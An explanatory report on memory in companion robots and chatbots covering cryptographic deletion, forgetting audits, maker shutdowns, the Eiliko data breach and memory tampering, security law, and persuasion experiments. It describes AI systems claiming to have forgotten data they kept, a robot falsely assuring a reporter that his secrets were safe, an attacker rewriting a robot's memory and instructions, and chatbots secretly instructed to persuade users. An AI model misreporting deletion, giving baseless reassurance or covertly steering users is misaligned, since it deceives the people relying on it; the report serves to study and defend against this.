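Ameur and colleagues propose a way to delete summaries and backups without finding them. Their system, Linera, encrypts every memory and computes each summary's key from the keys of everything the model read while writing the summary. When Elena asks it to forget a remark, Linera makes that remark's key impossible to compute. Every summary, fact and embedding that depended on the remark becomes unreadable too, including copies in old backups.

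They tested this with 71 planted secrets, such as door codes, and an attacker who later obtained every file and the current keys. The attacker recovered 70 of the secrets after ordinary deletion and none with Linera. When each entry had its own independent key, the attacker still recovered 67, because the model had copied the secrets into its summaries.

The cost is that the robot also loses innocent memories whose only connection to the divorce is that the model had it in view when writing them. If a memory draws on f turns and the user forgets a random share p of all turns, the memory survives with a probability of about

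(1 − p)ᶠ.

If Elena deletes 1% of her turns, a memory written from 4 turns has a 96% chance of surviving, while one written from 100 turns has only a 37% chance. The measured results followed this pattern. Deleting 1% of turns destroyed 73% of the derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions and reread earlier summaries, but only 3.8% when it took notes on four turns at a time. The short notes also led to better answers.

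The model can rewrite lost summaries from the surviving conversation, and in the tests this restored the quality of its answers. But a robot that deletes transcripts after 7 days will often have no conversation left to work from, which is another reason to prefer short notes. Linera also doesn't help if Elena told the robot about the divorce again in a conversation her request didn't cover, or if someone copied the memory before she made the request.

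### How an auditor can test deletion

A robot's statement that it has forgotten something is not evidence that the data was deleted. Ohrimenko (2026) found in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* that current models fail to delete information even when they claim to have forgotten it. Confirmation should come from the software that carried out the deletion, for example "Eleven entries were deleted, and the last backup expires on 14 June."

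Xie and colleagues built a benchmark that an auditor can adapt. It has 50 long invented dialogues with 135 requests to forget, and each dialogue has a control version in which small talk replaces the requests. Without this control, a system that never stored a fact would appear to have forgotten it. No system passed the test on more than 1.5% of the requests, and most passed on none.

That standard is very strict, since a system fails if it gets even one question wrong, whether about the forgotten facts or about three unrelated ones. But scores are still poor when forgetting and keeping are measured separately. The best score on direct questions about what the user had asked to be forgotten was 53.6%, from a model that kept the whole history in its prompt and so had deleted nothing. With GPT-5.6-Luna, the LangMem system scored 37.9% on forgetting but only 20.0% on keeping unrelated memories.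 Requests to forget a whole subject, like Elena's, were among the hardest. The benchmark covers only requests made in conversation, so a robot whose app has a proper delete button may do better.

To test whether a robot forgets on request, an auditor needs two of the same model. Over several days, the auditor tells both the same invented story about Elena's divorce, including her birthday and a made-up surname for the divorce lawyer, then waits for the software to write its summaries. The auditor then asks one robot to forget the divorce and chats with the other about the weather. Afterward, the auditor asks both about the divorce directly, then indirectly with questions such as "Has Elena ever been married?", "Would she enjoy a film about a separation?" and "Is the lawyer's name Brown or Quillerby?" The auditor also checks that the robot asked to forget still remembers Elena's birthday and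 can learn something new about her.

These questions can prove that a memory survived, but they can't prove that it was deleted, because a robot may still store information that doesn't appear in its answers. The auditor should therefore also search the robot's storage, the maker's servers and a restored backup for the invented surname. The number of trials matters because an auditor who plants 20 independent secrets and recovers none can only conclude, with 95% confidence, that the true recovery rate is no higher than 14%.

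### Whether a companion should forget by itself

The deletions described so far happen because a date has passed or someone has asked. Some researchers argue that a companion should forget much as people do. Patricia Vargas and colleagues raised the question in a 2009 paper, *To forget or not to forget*, and members of the same group later designed memories for companions. Ho, Lim and colleagues describe one design in *An Initial Memory Model for Virtual and Robot Companions*. Their companion forgets events by generalising them if they are ethically sensitive or have little long-term value. Vargas, Fernaeus and colleagues later examined such a memory under three major ethical theories in *Advocating an ethical memory model for artificial companions from a human-centred perspective*.

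*Forgetting Through Generalisation* (Lim, Enz and colleagues, 2011) describes software that generalises by looking for combinations of details that occur in at least four stored events. After five friendly exchanges with a user called Amy, it can infer that talking to Amy is desirable without keeping what she said. This removes detail but creates an inference. If Elena cried about her divorce on four evenings, the software might infer that she is upset in the evenings, which would be more useful to someone selling her something than any one conversation.

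"Forgetting" in this literature doesn't always mean deletion. Lim, Aylett and colleagues (2009), in *A Socially-Aware Memory for Companion Agents*, use "situational forgetting" to describe a companion that withholds sensitive data from the wrong listener but still stores it. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) objects that memories that only fade, as Kim's do, have not been deleted.

The moral case for real forgetting starts from ordinary friendships. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that people forgive and change more easily because both sides forget small embarrassments and quarrels, and that a machine which remembers everything gains power over a person who doesn't. The philosopher Ali Boyle, in *Why AI must learn to forget*, also argues that machines with perfect memories would be socially dangerous and inefficient. But Boyle's opening example, the deep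 embarrassment of failing to recognise a fellow philosopher after a long dinner conversation, shows that forgetting has drawbacks too.

That drawback is the main argument against forgetting, and the experiment with the maths robot suggests that it applies to machines too. In care, a robot's record from March that a man had stopped eating breakfast might help a nurse notice his decline in September. A man with dementia may also rely on the robot to remind him of his grandchildren's names.

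Evidence about what people prefer is limited and mixed. Lim and colleagues asked 64 people to imagine living with a robot companion for six months, and the participants preferred human-like forgetting to a permanent memory, even one they could erase. In a second study, 20 people watched videos of an on-screen companion. Significantly more of them found the conversation natural when the companion remembered only important events than when it remembered everything. Slightly more liked the version that remembered everything, but that difference could be due to chance. No participant in either study had lived with such a companion.

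Much of the disagreement comes down to whether the person can supply the information again. Elena can easily tell the robot her favourite tea again, so forgetting by default is the safer error for her. The man with dementia can't replace what the robot deletes, so forgetting is riskier for the facts his care depends on.

Neither case requires a robot to forget the way people do, since people often forget birthdays and remember insults. A robot can keep the grandchildren's names and delete the quarrel about them. Before entries expire, it could privately show the person a short list, ask whether to keep any, and delete them if the person doesn't reply. Deleting some memories can also benefit the maker by reducing computation. Bärmann and colleagues, whose humanoid learned from users' feedback what to keep, cut the computing needed per question by 35%.

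### Selling or inheriting a robot

If Maria sells her robot, its memories of her may be in three places: the robot's storage, the maker's servers and the app on her phone. Resetting the robot may not affect her account. If she only closes the account, the memories may remain in the robot's storage when the buyer receives it. In tests by Ameur and colleagues, an attacker with much the same access as the buyer obtained all the files after they had been deleted.

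The best preparation is to encrypt the memory from the first day, so that a reset only has to destroy the key. Maria should be able to trigger the reset with a button on the robot, without an internet connection or an account, because the maker may no longer exist by then. The reset must also unlink her account, or the buyer's conversations could end up in an app on Maria's phone. A care home that passes a robot from one resident to the next needs the same procedure each time.

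Deciding what to keep is harder after someone dies, because they can no longer say what they want. The GDPR does not apply to dead people's personal data, though EU member states may make their own rules. It still protects living people in the record, such as Paul. Suppose the father with the care companion dies and his daughter inherits it. She might treasure his stories about his childhood, but he may also have told the robot things about her that he never meant her to hear.

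The maker can ask a user while he is alive which memories his family may have after his death. If he leaves no instruction, the entries should expire on their normal dates, and his family should not have access to them in the meantime. They might lose something precious this way, so the robot should ask him early and again later. The robot also needs a rule for deaths that nobody reports, such as deleting the whole memory after six months without use.

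### When the maker closes

Moxie was a companion robot for children, sold by the US company Embodied. According to Heise's *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt*, its long-term memory let it bring up people, places and things from earlier conversations. Mozilla Foundation's *Moxie Robot* explains that pictures of a child never left the robot. Software turned them into "Facial Expression Datapoints", which did leave the robot, and deleted the originals.

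In December 2024 an investor withdrew and Embodied announced that it was closing. In its *Closing FAQs*, the company told families that its robot Moxie would probably stop working within days, that Moxie could do nothing without its servers, and that there would be no support staff or refunds. *What Happens When a Kid's Robot Best Friend Dies?* (Rowlands, 2026) quotes a feature by journalist Sara Harrison about children's distress, in which one child wailed, "I don't want her to leave."

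Embodied made two incompatible promises about the children's data. It would delete everything if the company dissolved, but if someone bought the company, the data would pass to the new owner, who would decide how to use them, subject to its own privacy policy and the law. Families could not tell which would happen, and no staff would be left to confirm a deletion.

Embodied also said in the FAQ that nobody could replicate Moxie's cloud services locally. It then released OpenMoxie, software that lets a family run basic features from its own computer. Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?* reports that OpenMoxie worked only on robots that had received a particular update before the servers shut down on 30 January 2025. The episode suggests that a maker could build a local mode before launch, when it still has engineers and its customers have time to install it.

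A separate company, Moxie Robots, later acquired the rights to the robot. It says it received none of the old data and that Moxie will not remember the child or their past conversations. This is good for privacy and shows that a buyer can take over a product without its memories, but it doesn't establish that Embodied deleted them. For a child who had grieved, it meant that the robot looked the same but no longer remembered them. A copy of the memory on the robot, under the family's control, could have avoided that without giving the new company any data.

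Some company sales may include users' conversations. Gil (2026), in *Character.AI Files for Bankruptcy Weeks After Disney Hired Its Former CEO*, reports that Character.AI, whose platform lets people chat with customised companions that have no physical body, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 to pursue a court-supervised sale. By late November, 42 attorneys general were trying to stop it from selling users' private conversations, according to Wright (2026), in *Character.ai Wants to Sell Millions of User Chats to the Highest Bidder*. There may be eager buyers for such records. Yildirim (2026), in *Elon Musk Reportedly Seeking Customer Data From Dead Startups to Train AI*, relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX has discussed buying failed startups' customer data. If a buyer trained a model on a robot's memories, deleting them from the model would be impractical.

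Andriella and colleagues treat the end of a personalised robot's life as a phase of its design, alongside data collection and evaluation. A school or care provider's contract can cover that phase by requiring notice before a shutdown, a copy of each person's memories in a readable form, a local mode, and deletion before any sale unless the person agrees to the transfer. But a company that has run out of money may break its contracts, so the school or care provider should also ask what data the maker would still hold if it closed. If the robot keeps the encryption key and the maker's servers store only encrypted memories, anyone who buys the company gets files they can't read. If the maker does hold readable conversations, a 7-day retention limit with 30-day backups leaves 1,480 conversation turns per household instead of 43,800.

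## Protecting the memory from theft and tampering

A maker can follow a careful retention schedule and still expose all the data it keeps. The best example is Eiliko, a keychain-sized robot from Energize Lab, because a researcher showed that an outsider could read and change its memory.

### The Eiliko case

The Verge, a technology news site, published its investigation in October 2026. According to TechSpot, security researcher Sammy Azdoufal could access 13 million conversations from what appeared to be the entire active fleet of 68,000 robots, or about 190 conversations per robot. The data included more than 31,000 profiles of children. The company stored its guesses about people's personalities and troubles with their email and IP addresses, so anyone with access to the data could also email a user described as isolated.

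The Verge then tested a new Eiliko. Its reporter, whom LiFO's *Το ρομπότ που άκουγε τα μυστικά των παιδιών είχε 13 εκατομμύρια συνομιλίες* (2026) names as Sean Hollister, bought the robot in August and talked to it for ten minutes the next day. When he asked whether it shared what it heard, it replied, "Your secrets are safe with me." Azdoufal had a complete transcript of the conversation within minutes.

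That sentence may not have been written by anyone at the company. A language model playing a friendly companion will readily give a reassuring answer, even though it cannot check how secure its maker's servers are. Makers should therefore write the answers to privacy questions and have the robot recite them.

EnergizeLab had made more careful promises in its *Software Privacy Policy* (2025). It told customers that its robots keep an encrypted face template on the device and do not store or transmit original photographs, and that it encrypts voice recordings when sending them to service partners and deletes them after processing. But TechSpot reports that the service stored photographs of children and short audio recordings, one with a baby crying in the background, at publicly accessible web addresses. Even if the company had kept its promises about faces and recordings, the conversations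 and the profiles drawn from them would still have been exposed.

TechSpot reported on 17 October that Energize Lab would not answer questions about the exposed data. Azdoufal's access doesn't show that criminals copied the records, but customers need the company to tell them whether anyone else got in. They may also struggle to get compensation, because the company's terms limit its liability to what the customer paid for the product, as far as the law allows.

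Retailers and lawmakers have since acted against AI toys, though mainly because of broader worries about children. Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, reports that Amazon removed toys from at least eight brands and now requires sellers of AI toys to get approval first. Energize Lab was not among the brands named, and AI companions marketed to adults stayed on sale. California will impose a four-year ban on selling certain AI companion toys designed for under-16s from 1 January 2027, and New York will impose a five-year ban on certain chatbot toys for children aged 12 and under from 22 February. Energize Lab describes its products as "intended for all users", so it may argue that neither ban covers Eiliko, despite the 31,000 children's profiles.

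### Reading the memory and rewriting it

Security engineers distinguish confidentiality, which means only authorized people can read data, from integrity, which means only authorized people can change it. Eiliko lacked both, and each failure harms people in a different way.

The failure of confidentiality helps a fraudster choose victims. A fraudster normally has to approach many people to find one who is lonely and has no relative to consult. Azdoufal could search the conversations by keyword, and the profiles already showed which people distrusted their families. The conversations would also help a fraudster sound genuine, since a caller who knows about Maria's hospital appointment can easily pretend to be from the hospital.

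An attacker who tampers with a robot's memory can use the robot against its owner. Azdoufal changed the memory of Hollister's robot and the way its language model responded. The robot began calling Hollister Martha and described a car accident that had supposedly killed both parents. It also said the Earth was flat, and when Hollister objected that a teacher had taught otherwise, it replied, "Your teacher is wrong, the Earth is flat, I verified it myself". In a later test, it gave sexually explicit, coercive commands. Azdoufal said an attacker could make similar changes to every robot in the fleet at once.

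Some of the model's safeguards survived, and it still warned Hollister against getting into a stranger's car. But such safeguards can't protect the owner's life story. A model has learned from its training data that the Earth is round, so a maker can at least test whether it still says so. Its only information about Hollister's parents comes from the memory, so it can't tell a false entry from a true one.

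Hollister knew that the robot was saying something false, but a man with dementia who relies on his robot for his grandchildren's names might not. Even a much more ordinary falsehood could hurt him. If someone changed the record of whether he had taken his tablets, the robot might remind him to take a second dose. Nobody would notice anything odd, because the robot would use the same voice and words as on any other day.

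### Other robots and toys

Azdoufal had found a similar weakness in another company's robots eight months earlier. He wanted to steer his new DJI Romo, a robot vacuum, with a PlayStation controller, and used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that this gave him access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, including their camera feeds, microphones and floor plans. He had not set out to attack anyone, so makers can't assume that only a determined expert would find such a flaw.

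Toy companies have exposed children's conversations in the same way. In January 2026, two researchers got into a web console belonging to Bondu, which makes AI-powered stuffed animals. *Hacking An AI Children's Toy*, by one of the researchers (Thacker, 2026), says they could see every child's transcripts, relatives' names, the goals parents had set for the child, and the past conversations that the company fed to its language model as context. HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids* reports that anyone with a Gmail account could log in. Bondu quickly closed the console and said it had found no misuse beyond the researchers' access.

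In February, two US senators wrote to the toy maker Miko about a public database that seemed to contain all of its toy's spoken replies. 700WLW's *AI Toy Maker Reportedly Exposed Thousands Of Responses To Children* (2026) reports that the files held only the toy's side of the conversations but often included children's names and details of what was discussed. A robot that uses its memory well repeats what people have told it, so its maker has to protect its replies as carefully as what people say to it. The problem predates chatbots; Fortune (2017) covered a leak at CloudPets, whose stuffed animals carried voice messages between children and their parents.

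According to Which?'s *Enabot Ebo Air smart robot hacking flaw found, and fixed*, the security lab Modux found that an earlier flaw in the Enabot Ebo Air, a small home robot on wheels, let an attacker drive it around, record video and speak through it without the household knowing. Keeping the robot's memory empty would have given little protection, because an intruder could still have used the robot to make new recordings.

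### Separate access rights

The most basic defence against fleet-wide access is to give each robot its own credential, a secret that proves its identity to the server. At every request, the server must check that the record belongs to the robot or person asking for it. If it checked only that the request came from a genuine customer, any customer could read everyone else's records. With separate credentials and this ownership check, someone who steals the credential from Maria's robot gets only Maria's memories.

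The maker should also separate permission to read the robot's memory from permission to change it. A daughter who checks whether her father has eaten doesn't need to edit what he told the robot. An engineer investigating a crash rarely needs to see any conversations.

Even if each robot has separate access rights, attackers can still reach the data through staff accounts. Bondu's console displayed every child's records together, so one login by the wrong person was enough to expose them all. A safer console would show an employee only one household's data, for one support request and with the customer's agreement, and then end the access automatically. An intruder who takes over the server that checks access rights can still bypass these limits.

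### Encryption and who holds the key

When a maker advertises encryption, a buyer should ask who can decrypt the data. Encryption during transmission stops someone on the Wi-Fi network from reading the data, but the server still receives readable text. If the company encrypts its database and keeps the key on the same system, an intruder who takes over that system can read the data as easily as the company can.

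The protection is much stronger if only the owner's devices hold the key. The maker can then store a backup without being able to read it. But it can't search the backup either, so the robot has to decrypt its memories and search them itself. This doesn't take much storage. Maria's 40 conversation turns a day add up to 43,800 in three years. If each has an embedding of 1,536 numbers, as in the robot head Kim, and each number takes up four bytes, the embeddings need

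43,800 × 1,536 × 4 ≈ 269 million bytes,

or about 270 megabytes, which fits easily on a cheap memory card.

Generating a good reply takes far more computing power, so many robots will still send a few retrieved memories to a model in a data centre. The model's supplier can read those memories, and so can any intruder in its systems at the time. They can't read the rest of the archive, which makes this design much safer than the one Energize Lab used.

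The main drawback of encrypting a robot's memory with a key that only its owner holds is that people lose keys. If Maria forgets her passphrase and her robot breaks, nobody can restore its memory. She could give a recovery key to her daughter, but then her daughter could read everything too. The maker should let Maria choose between those risks when she sets up the robot and change her choice later.

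### A log of changes

A change log records when each memory entered the system, what changed later, and who or what made the change. The source might be Maria's own voice, the app on her daughter's phone, the model's inference, or a command from the maker's server. In Hollister's case, a log could have shown that the entry about the car accident did not come from a conversation with the reporter. The robot could then have refused to use it.

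An intruder might try to alter the log as well. To make this detectable, the software can compute a hash for each entry, a short fingerprint that changes completely if the text changes at all. It computes each hash from the new entry and the previous hash:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ).

If someone edits an entry from March, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. The intruder could recompute the whole chain, so Maria's phone should keep its own copy of the latest hash. The robot compares that copy with its own latest hash and warns her if they differ. This reveals the tampering, but she needs a backup to restore the original entry.

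The log must not keep the text of memories that the user has deleted. If it contained the text of every memory, Elena's divorce would still be recorded there after she had asked the robot to forget it. The log can instead store a hash computed from each memory's text and a random number, which the software deletes along with the memory. If the hash were computed from the text alone, someone could test guesses such as "Elena is divorced" until one produced the same hash.

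A maker also has to protect the robot's instructions, since Azdoufal changed how the model responded as well as what it remembered. The usual method is a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but any robot can check. The robot accepts new instructions only if they carry the maker's signature. The maker should keep the signing key away from the servers that run the conversations, or an intruder who breaks into those servers could get the key too.

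None of this stops a person from lying to the robot. If Maria's nephew tells it that she has promised him her car, the log correctly records that he said so, and every signature is valid. The robot should therefore name the source when it uses the memory ("Your nephew told me you promised him the car"), so that Maria has a chance to object. If it states the promise as fact, she may doubt herself.

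### Independent testing

Outsiders found the flaws in Eiliko, the Romo, Bondu's console and the Ebo Air, so a maker's own assurance should count for little. But a test covers only what the testers examine. Miko told Giella that US PIRG Education Fund's 2026 report had named Miko the platform with the most consistent safety guardrails. That finding is about the toy's conversations, not whether a stranger can download them. The same report did find a privacy failure in another toy, which took photographs even though the testers had turned on a setting to prevent it.

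A school or care provider should ask for a test of the robot, the app and the maker's servers together. In one essential check, the tester logs in to one test account and tries to read or change the memory of another, then tries again with a support employee's login. The maker must give written permission, because testing its servers without permission may be illegal. The maker should also publish an address where other researchers can report flaws without being threatened with a lawsuit.

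A software update can introduce a new flaw just a week after a thorough test, so the contract should require testing after major changes as well as every year.

### Why on-device storage is not enough

Keeping the memory on the robot does not remove all of these risks, but it does prevent the worst outcome, in which a thief gets every household's memory at once. Suppose thieves steal the robot from 1 in 100 homes each year. In a fleet of 68,000, that is 680 stolen memories. If the company instead stores all the memories centrally and has a 1 in 100 chance each year of losing all of them, the expected number is also 680. But stealing 680 robots takes 680 break-ins, while a single central breach would let a thief search all 68,000 households for the loneliest people.

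On-device storage protects only the data that stays on the device. Energize Lab told customers that it kept face templates there, but this did not protect their conversations. EAI Robotics makes a broader promise in its *Privacy Policy* (2026), saying that it does not upload camera video or control commands from its humanoid and four-legged robots, and that users can connect locally without signing in. An auditor can check such a promise by recording the robot's outgoing network traffic during a normal day. Other people on the home network may still be able to reach the robot, so it needs to authenticate them.

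A burglar who steals a robot with unencrypted memory can read all of it. Encryption helps if the key is stored in a chip designed to resist extraction and the robot requires a passcode after losing power. A companion robot can't require a passcode as often as phones do, because it has to be ready to talk. Even after a power cut, someone with dementia may not be able to unlock it. The maker could leave that person's medication schedule available without a passcode and lock everything else. The memory can also be exposed when an owner resells the robot without erasing it.

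An abusive partner is harder to guard against than a burglar, because he already lives in the house and may have set up the robot. If the key goes to the owner and he is the account holder, he will have it. He could learn who visited while he was out and what his partner said about leaving. He could also edit the memory so that the robot contradicts her recollection of an argument.

Separate keys for each adult would help, as would a screen showing everyone who has access. Each person's alerts and log should be visible only to that person, since a message saying that someone has deleted a conversation could put them in danger from another person in the home. The other person could still force them to unlock their log, and the only reliable protection against that is for the robot not to have stored the conversation.

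Remote operators see the home whether or not the robot stores anything. When 1X opened orders for its humanoid NEO, it said a human operator could guide the robot remotely through chores it had not yet learned. The operator needs the camera to fold a shirt but doesn't need the robot's memories of the household, so the maker can keep those memories separate from the camera feed. The maker can also require someone in the home to approve each session and show clearly on the robot when a person is watching. It needs to protect the remote-control system too, since an intruder who took it over could do what Modux found possible with the Ebo Air.

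A robot that stays offline also misses security updates. It should be able to fetch and verify signed updates without uploading its memory.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will make many of these defences a legal requirement. It applies to products with digital elements sold in the EU, even if the maker is based elsewhere. It also covers remote processing that the maker designed and the product needs in order to work, so a company can't exclude the servers behind its robot's memory.

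Most requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act apply from 11 December 2027. Makers must assess a product's security risks and sell it with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities. Where the risk assessment shows a need, they must protect data from unauthorised access, for instance by encryption, and protect data, commands and programs from changes the user has not authorised. The Act also calls for logging of access and changes to data, which users can switch off, and for a way to remove all data permanently.

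Makers must fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years, and give outsiders a way to report flaws. A family that keeps its robot for ten years may therefore go without security updates for half that time. Fines for the most serious breaches of the Act can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Many makers will be able to assess their own products under the Act. Makers of general-purpose home assistants and of internet-connected toys that talk or film need an outside assessment unless they fully apply recognised standards or a suitable certification scheme. A companion robot sold for adults may fall outside both categories, even if it stores more about its owner than a toy does.

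Since 11 September 2026, the Act has required makers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to the authorities, with a first warning within 24 hours. It defines active exploitation as the work of a malicious actor, so access by a researcher such as Azdoufal would probably not count. The GDPR separately requires companies to report personal data breaches, normally within 72 hours of discovering them, and this duty can apply whatever the intruder's motives.

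The reporting duty covers robots already on the market, but the security requirements do not apply to units placed on the market before 11 December 2027 unless the maker substantially modifies them afterwards. A care home that buys robots in early 2027 may use them for years without the Act's main protections. It can write the same requirements into its contract now, including the length of the support period and the right to test the servers.

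## Judging how much influence the memory gives

Good security keeps strangers out of a robot's memory, but the maker can still use that memory to influence the person it describes. For example, memory could help the maker sell a premium subscription to a widower in four ways. The robot could tailor its argument to his profile, for instance by pointing out that subscribers can talk about chess for as long as they like. It could make the offer when he is vulnerable, such as on Sunday evenings, when he is loneliest. It could earn his trust by remembering his late wife's name and his bad hip, so that he believes what it says about the subscription. And it could make him reluctant to switch robots, because a new one would have to learn about his life from the beginning.

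To find out how much memory adds to a system's influence, researchers have to compare the same system with and without memory. Some of the most striking results come from a different comparison, and most of the large experiments used chatbots instead of robots.

### Tailoring the argument to the person

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, recruited 820 people in the United States for ten-minute online debates. Each participant first gave their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The software then assigned them a proposition, such as whether the penny should stay in circulation, and a side to argue. Some participants debated another person and others debated GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent could see the participant's personal details, and the researchers told GPT-4 to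 use them to tailor its arguments. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate.

When GPT-4 had the personal data, the odds that people ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.7% higher than when they debated a human without the data. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if 30 in 100 people would have moved towards a human opponent, about 44 in 100 would have moved towards GPT-4. The published version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), covers 900 people and gives almost the same figure, 81.2%. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than the humans 64.4% of the time.

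Both figures compare GPT-4 plus data with human beings, so they include whatever advantage GPT-4 has simply as a debater. Without the data, its odds were 21.3% higher than a human's, a difference that could be due to chance. Dividing one result by the other gives an estimate of what the data alone contributed:

1.817 / 1.213 ≈ 1.50,

or 50% higher odds. This would be a large effect, but it comes from two groups of only 150 people each. Judging by the margins of error in the working paper, it is close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. Human debaters who could see their opponent's data did not do significantly better than those who couldn't.

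*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three much larger experiments, in which 19 models tried to persuade 76,977 people in the UK to adopt positions on 707 political issues. In the personalised versions, the model had each person's starting opinion and their written reasons for it, and in some versions it also used nine facts about them, such as age and party. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 percentage points to the change in people's agreement, and no method added more than one point.

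| | Salvi and colleagues | Hackenburg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 820 in the US (900 in the published version) | 76,977 in the UK |
| Personal data | Six survey answers, such as age and political affiliation | Starting opinion and reasons, sometimes with nine further facts |
| Format | A structured ten-minute debate | A free conversation, about nine minutes on average |
| Main comparison | AI with data against humans without it | AI with data against AI without it |
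| Result | 81.7% higher odds of agreeing more | 0.43 percentage points more agreement |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Hackenburg and colleagues made the comparison that matters for memory, with enough people to measure a small effect. They also found that a model instructed to argue with facts and evidence moved people's opinions by 10.60 points, against 8.34 for one told only to be as persuasive as it could. That difference was about five times the effect of giving the model information about the person. A company that wanted to persuade its customers would therefore gain more from its choice of model and prompt than from stored information about them. It might also mislead them more, because the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

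Neither team gave its models anything like a year of private conversation. Ireri (2025) argues in *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember* that if tailoring works with such rudimentary data, it will probably work better with the details people volunteer to a system that remembers them. One of Ireri's examples is a University of Zurich experiment on Reddit, in which software inferred users' age, gender and politics from their posts. AI messages tailored to those users were up to six times as persuasive as messages by humans. This figure again compares AI with humans. The researchers never published the study because the users, who had not known they were in it, objected strongly.

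There is some reason to doubt Ireri's extrapolation. The models in the larger experiments had people's reasons in their own words, which should help more in an argument than knowing their age, but the models still gained very little. Those arguments were about politics, though, where people may respond mainly to information. Personal knowledge may count for more in selling a subscription to a companion, because the product is company. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Matz and others in which messages that ChatGPT matched to people's psychological profiles had more influence than generic ones, including on how much people were willing to pay or donate.

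### Choosing the moment

A robot that can detect when its owner feels low may be able to persuade them without a good argument. None of the experiments described here tested a system that waited for such moments, but Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested months of hidden influence in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks so that the voters would get used to it and trust it.

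For the next eight weeks, some participants used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, some of this second group had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds on the issue.

The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. Support for a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month changed by 1 percentage point with the covert persuasion and by 21 points with the open conversation. The 1-point change could be due to chance, although the small shift across the full set of questions narrowly reached statistical significance.

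Part of the explanation is that the covert message rarely came up. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was supposed to persuade never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. The covert message was also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open message. But rarity doesn't explain everything. People whose habits gave the chatbot the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those whose habits gave it the fewest, yet their opinions moved no further.

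The covert group also became slightly more likely to say the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A robot maker whose product dropped hints about politics or subscriptions into ordinary chat could expect small gains and some annoyed customers.

The chatbot study doesn't rule out covert influence by a trusted robot. The chatbot had to wait for people to start a conversation on a suitable subject, whereas a companion such as ElliQ speaks first every morning. The chatbot's instruction concerned a topic, not the user's state of mind. The participants were ordinary voters who knew they were in a study, and four weeks with a chatbot is short compared with years of living with a robot. People who had trusted the chatbot beforehand moved further than those who hadn't (0.060 against 0.021 standard deviations), but that difference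 could easily be chance.

A smaller test within the same project is more worrying for robots. During the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. It had instructions to present social media more positively to some of them, and it gave the others a balanced account. The slanted version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as much as the eight weeks of passing remarks, and 0.101 of that remained three weeks later. Hidden influence thus works much better when people are already talking about the subject. If the widower asks his robot which hearing aid to buy, its maker can influence his choice without having to bring up the subject.

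The covert effect was also larger among people who had recently given the chatbot an opening to mention basic income. About a quarter of those who completed the final survey had done so within the previous day, and among them the effect was 0.099 standard deviations, roughly three times the overall figure. For openings within the previous week, it was 0.059. Velez and colleagues warn against treating this as cause and effect, because the grouping depends on what people chose to talk about. But if the influence of a passing remark does fade within days, it is a poor way to change someone's politics, because the opinion has to last until polling day. It would still be adequate for selling a subscription, which takes only a few seconds to buy.

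A machine can also change people's views considerably in a few minutes while being open about its aim. Hackenburg and colleagues found that around 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. Under the definition that Susser and colleagues use, such a conversation is persuasion because the person can see what is happening. The conversation is harder to classify if the robot argues openly but chose a particular evening because its records show that the person cannot bear being alone.

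### Earning trust by remembering

People who watched videos of the robot head Kim rated it more trustworthy when it used facts about them. Two longer experiments with chatbots tested whether memory has such effects over days or weeks of real conversation.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked 992 people to talk to a chatbot about their personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received a summary of all its earlier conversations with the person. A second group's chatbot had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third group's chatbot had no information about the person. People in the first two groups could tell that the chatbot had information about them.

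All three groups felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, and found it more competent and useful. Neither memory nor the questionnaire profile affected these changes. Talking to the chatbot every day seems to have created most of the rapport that one might credit to its memory. At the end, participants judged the chatbot's suggestions for unusual uses of a household object, believing that their bonus depended partly on avoiding impossible ones. Those whose chatbot had a memory accepted no more impossible suggestions than the others.

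Two findings point the other way. People whose chatbot had a memory accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions (d = 0.17). They also told it more about themselves, averaging 3.34 pieces of personal information per session, against 3.04 in the group whose chatbot knew nothing. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but disclosure rose significantly faster in the memory group over the five days. These were exploratory results among many comparisons, so one or both may be flukes.

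The disclosure result would matter a good deal if it held up, because a system that remembers would get people to say more and would then have more to remember. People might not notice that they were saying more. When Akbulut and colleagues asked participants how deep and intimate their conversations had been, the memory group's answers did not differ from other participants'.

After the five days, people in the memory group and in the group without personalisation were also less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice than before. The questionnaire group showed no such decline. This could matter for influence because friends often point out when a subscription is a waste of money. But every participant used a chatbot, so the results don't show what effect five days of thinking about their relationships would have had without one.

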